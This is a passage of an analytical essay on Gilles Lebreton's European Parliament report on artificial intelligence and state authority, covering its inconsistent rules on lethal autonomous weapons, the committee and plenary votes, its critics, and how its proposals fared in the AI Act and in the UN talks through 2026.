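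Lebreton's draft avoided this problem because it defined LAWS by their ability to find a target and decide to attack it without human intervention. A weapon with that ability can still operate under supervision, so it made sense to allow it when a human could take over and to ban it when nobody could. The draft did ban systems with the "human out of the loop". The contradiction arose when the committee adopted a definition based on the absence of control, very close to one that Ros Sempere had proposed, but kept the rules that Lebreton had written for his own definition.

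Most of the inconsistency disappears if "LAWS" is read in two senses. In paragraphs 27 and 29 it would mean weapons that have escaped human control, which the report would ban. In paragraphs 34 and 37 it would mean weapons that can act alone but remain under human control, which the report would regulate. The text gives this reading some support. Paragraph 41 refers to LAWS "without meaningful human control", which would be redundant if all LAWS lacked such control by definition. Paragraph 34 also bans systems entirely outside human control, with no exceptions.

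The French defence ethics committee adopted a similar solution in 2021, as EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre* notes. It used SALA for fully autonomous lethal weapons and SALIA for lethal weapons that incorporate some autonomy. Lebreton's report could have avoided the contradiction with a second term of this kind.

However, the two positions still differ on how much control is enough. Paragraph 27 requires a human operator to take the decision to select a target and to use lethal force, while paragraph 34 requires that a human be able to take back command at any time. Suppose a ship's gun picks out an approaching boat and fires unless an officer stops it within a few seconds. The officer can take back command but has not chosen the target, so the gun meets the second requirement but not the first. Paragraph 34 also calls for meaningful human intervention in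 lethal decisions, which a strict reader could take to rule out the gun as well. The right to take back command, which was Lebreton's own test, would then no longer be enough to make a weapon lawful.

This disagreement matters more in practice than the ban on fully autonomous weapons. A July 2020 report by the French Assemblée nationale concluded that such weapons were of no operational interest to the armed forces and that systems described as autonomous were rarely fully so. Armies can readily give up weapons they do not want, but they are much more interested in supervised weapons such as the gun in the example, and the European Parliament report sets two different standards for those.

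### AI as a challenge to the authority of the state

Outside his own report, Lebreton also tabled amendments in the summer of 2020 to Parliament's texts on AI in criminal law, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Gilles LEBRETON related to 2020/2016(INI)*. He proposed recommending a temporary ban on facial recognition in criminal matters until strict rules existed, and changing a statement that AI "will" help to reduce crime to say that it "may". The section on state authority in his own draft report had no provision on facial recognition, but paragraph 56 of the final report, a request that the Commission consider a moratorium, is close to the ban he had proposed in the criminal law amendments.

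JURI's draft opinion on criminal law considered it necessary to clarify whether AI could take over law enforcement decisions. In another of these amendments, Lebreton proposed replacing this with a warning against "the temptation to delegate". Yet paragraph 68 of his own report leaves open whether to delegate such decisions partly to AI, provided that a human controls the final decision. His role as rapporteur is therefore poor evidence that he agreed with every paragraph of the report.

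Parltrack's *155 Plenary speeches of Gilles LEBRETON* lists speeches by him in the plenary debates on AI of 19 October 2020 and 3 May 2022, but none on his own report. On 20 January 2021, the day Parliament adopted the report, he spoke about workers' right to disconnect.

The day after the vote, he announced the adoption of "the RN report" and described its subject as "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes the announcement, adds that he expected the resolution to influence future EU rules. His word "sovereignty" replaced the official title's term, state authority, and suited his party better. It fits armies and courts but hardly fits medicine, where the report mostly protects patients and doctors.

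In the explanatory statement, the part of the report where he could speak for himself, Lebreton presents AI as a challenge to international law and, more broadly, to the authority of states. He adds that the report's unifying theme is an awareness that AI can endanger democratic principles and the rule of law. This partly explains why he covered killer robots, hospital software and technology companies in the same text. In each case he feared that decisions would pass from people who are legally accountable for them to machines or companies that are not.

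He ends with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's warning, from the 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, that we are most completely at the mercy of technology when we regard it as neutral. Heidegger was attacking the common view that technology is only a means to human ends, good or bad depending on who uses it. He thought modern technology also changes how people see the world, so that a river, for example, becomes a supply of power. Lebreton drew the practical lesson that the law must govern AI. His draft had warned against letting "the power of algorithms" override democracy and the rule of law, but the committee replaced that phrase with a more general reference to AI and robotics.

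The quotation is in tension with what he told the press. AI "must always remain a tool", he said in the European Parliament's *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, and must never replace humans or relieve them of their responsibility. Heidegger thought that seeing technology as a tool prevented people from understanding it, and he was sceptical of the wish to master it. Lebreton can answer that he was stating a rule, not describing a fact, since he would not need to insist that AI remain a tool unless it might become something else. That position is coherent for a lawyer, but it relies on legal control more than Heidegger would probably have accepted.

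## Who supported the AI report, who opposed it, and what came of its proposals?

JURI adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions. The roll call at the end of Lebreton's report shows that the right voted for it as a bloc, with seven votes from the EPP, three from ID, including Lebreton's, and two from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), which included Fratelli d'Italia. Two members of the liberal group Renew, one Green and one non-attached member also voted for it. Two other Renew members, another Green and the only member of the Left present voted against.

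Parltrack lists two of the four opponents, the Green Sergey Lagodinsky and Emmanuel Maurel of the Left, among the shadow rapporteurs, so they knew the text well. Maurel, Séjourné and the liberal Pascal Durand were French, while the liberals who voted in favour were a Dane and a Spaniard. Rivalry with the RN in France may therefore have played a part, although the French conservative Geoffroy Didier supported the report.

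Five members of the Socialists and Democrats (García del Blanco, Ros Sempere, Franco Roberti, Bettina Vollath and Tiemo Wölken) were present but are not listed as voting for, voting against or abstaining. The official report gives no reason. Ros Sempere had put more work into amending the text than most of those who voted. The text would have passed even if all five had voted against it.

### The plenary votes

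On 20 January 2021 the full Parliament adopted the resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The votes in favour were 53 per cent of the total, including abstentions, though Tigner called the result "overwhelming" in *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. At the same session a report on Europe's transport network passed by 657 votes to 8.

MEPs can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, or on particular words in it, which are dropped if no majority supports them. The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021) give the totals for each such vote on Lebreton's report, including these:

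| Wording (paragraph) | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS only as a last resort and under strict human control (34) | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| The rest of 34, including the ban on systems outside human control | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| LAWS only in defined cases, with authorisation procedures set in advance (37) | 362 | 301 | 30 |
| The arms race is moving faster than the law (33) | 396 | 274 | 23 |
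| Independent audits of AI, including high-risk state and military systems (22) | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| Assess the consequences of a facial recognition moratorium before considering one (56) | 345 | 323 | 25 |

Parliament voted by a margin of only 46 to keep the sentence from Lebreton's draft that made lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) lawful under human control, and by 61 to keep his paragraph on authorisation. Deleting both would have removed most of the conflict between banning the weapons and regulating them. The vote on facial recognition was even closer. Without the disputed words, Parliament would have asked the Commission to consider a moratorium without first assessing the consequences.

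These totals do not show how each group voted. The Greens and the Left together had just over 110 seats, so about 160 of the 274 votes against must have come from other members, most plausibly Socialists and liberals.

Some of those members may have objected to the weapons text and others to helping a rapporteur from ID. There is better evidence for the first motive. While 314 members rejected the opening sentence of paragraph 34, only eight opposed the rest of it, so the 314 were not simply voting against anything Lebreton proposed. They accepted the ban on weapons outside human control but rejected the permission that came with it. More members voted against that permission than against the whole resolution.

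On 17 November 2020 the civil liberties committee adopted its contribution to the report by 56 votes to 4. Its rapporteur was Patryk Jaki, a Polish nationalist from the ECR, and every Socialist, liberal and Green who took part voted in favour. One of them was Vollath, who three weeks later was among the five Socialists missing from JURI's roll call. A rapporteur from the nationalist right was therefore not enough to put the left off, and the passages on social scoring, deepfakes and facial recognition can hardly have done so either, since the civil liberties text contained them.

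ID may still have been a special case, since the cordon sanitaire applied to it but not to the ECR. Some members probably voted against the resolution because of its author, but none is known to have said so publicly.

### Was the report too weak on autonomous weapons?

Because the report was ambiguous, accounts of it soon contradicted each other. After the committee vote, the European Parliament's press service said that LAWS would be "lawful only if subject to human control". After the plenary vote, Tigner wrote that the report called for a ban on them. B2, a news site on European defence, described Parliament's position as firm but said that some still considered it too weak.

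Santopinto (2024) made that criticism in detail in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, written for IRIS, a French think tank. He found the 2021 resolution far more ambiguous than the 2018 one. His main argument is that arms manufacturers cannot build a weapon that chooses by itself to kill if a human must take the decision to fire, but they can if a human need only have control, as long as they add a means of supervision. The supervisor may then watch without doing anything, and only the soldiers who use the weapon are under any real restriction.

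This is a good objection to the word "control", but the word was not new. Santopinto himself notes that the 2018 resolution already defined LAWS by the absence of "meaningful human control". The conditions under which states could use the weapons were new in 2021. Santopinto suggests two reasons for the softer line: MEPs changed their minds as military AI came to look unavoidable, and they had to compromise between a strict camp and a permissive one. The vote of 360 to 314 fits the second explanation better, because much of Parliament had not softened its position.

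Lebreton is not known to have answered this criticism, but his working document of April 2020 implies the reply that some rules of use are better than a ban the military powers ignore. He could also point to paragraph 26, which requires a supervisor to understand the situation well enough to step in.

One of Santopinto's examples supports this implied reply. In 2018 Parliament left autonomous air defence out of its definition of LAWS because such systems can save more lives than they take. Yet Russia has reportedly fired S-300 missiles, designed for air defence, at ground targets in Ukraine. When the same missile can do both jobs, a rule about how armies use it is easier to write than a ban on that type of weapon. The reply is much weaker on the point about manufacturers. Lebreton had spent part of his career studying what governments do in emergencies, and a government that owns a weapon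 able to choose its own targets can drop the supervision in an emergency.

### From the report to the AI Act

In the European Parliament's press release, Lebreton presented the report as preparation for the Commission's coming proposal on AI. When Parliament adopted it, he called it "the RN report", which gave his party rather too much credit, because the requests on social scoring and deepfakes came almost word for word from Jaki's committee. The party remained interested in AI. The Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025) collects papers from a June 2023 colloquium in Paris, and its title ("meeting the challenge") reflects a view close to Lebreton's, that Europe must learn to handle AI.

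The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, three months after the vote. Its formal response to the report is dated 9 July 2021, according to the European Parliament's procedure file, but the contents are unconfirmed. The Commission had been working towards a law since at least its white paper of February 2020, so any resemblance between the report and the Act is poor evidence that the report influenced the Act.

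Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lebreton's vote is unconfirmed. At least one member of his ID group, the Italian Matteo Adinolfi, voted for the law, so the group did not oppose it as a bloc.

The report proposed an explicit ban on public authorities using large-scale social scoring to restrict citizens' rights. The Act largely meets this proposal, and its ban, in force since February 2025, also covers companies. The ban applies only when a score based on people's behaviour or character leads to treatment that is disproportionate, or that harms them in a setting unrelated to the original data. For example, a town could not refuse a family a nursery place because of a score based on unpaid library fines.

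The report also called for the makers of deepfakes to state that the material is not original. Under the Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty is lighter for art and satire, which the report did not exempt. The Act has no exact counterpart to the report's call for strict limits on deepfakes in elections, but it classifies AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

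On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved amendments that postpone those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the amended text also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards against this. This ban goes well beyond the report, which had recommended labels, research and limits on electoral use.

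Paragraph 1 of the report called for a common European legal framework that included military uses, but Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, explains that the exclusion rests on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. The Act covers a military system that someone puts to civilian use, but not a civilian system that an army adapts for war. The Council insisted on the exclusion, and France was among the governments that wanted to limit the Act's restrictions, as Santopinto recounts.

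The exclusion was a defeat for the resolution, though perhaps less of one for Lebreton, its rapporteur. In his explanatory statement, he wanted the law to govern military AI while respecting the powers of the states and of the UN. Keeping defence in national hands is easy to reconcile with that position and with his party's view of Europe.

EU funding is the one area where a binding rule restricts autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund's regulation, adopted in April 2021, contains the exclusion that the report welcomed, for weapons that allow no meaningful human control, but it still allows funding of countermeasures for defensive purposes. Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the exclusion when the report came to a vote, so the report cannot have caused it. On Santopinto's reading, a company could lawfully use the Fund to develop a weapon that selects its own targets,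 provided that it also built in supervision, though he found no sign that the EU had paid for one. Even so, the law is closer to Lebreton's proposal to fund LAWS research than the committee's rejection of it would suggest.

### The United Nations talks at the end of 2026

Lebreton predicted that a treaty banning LAWS was unlikely, and more than six years later there is no sign of one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called such weapons "morally repugnant" in 2018 and later asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In January 2026, Torregrosa Basco found that more than a decade of talks had produced no consensus and no binding rules. The mandate of the UN's group of experts expires at the end of 2026, according to a draft resolution of the Assemblée nationale, and it is unclear whether governments have agreed on what should replace it.

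Lebreton preferred rules on using the weapons to a ban, but the powers that will not accept a ban have so far not accepted strict rules either. The experts have adopted eleven principles, among them that humans remain responsible for the decision to use the weapons and that states must check whether new weapons are legal. These principles are vague and not binding. According to Santopinto, by 2024 France, Germany and the EU's delegation had not persuaded the other participants to agree on what human control means.

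The EU has not settled its own position on autonomous weapons either. Paragraph 35 of the report called for an urgent common position, which would need the agreement of every member state. On 5 May 2026, Socialist deputies in the Assemblée nationale tabled a resolution that again called for one.
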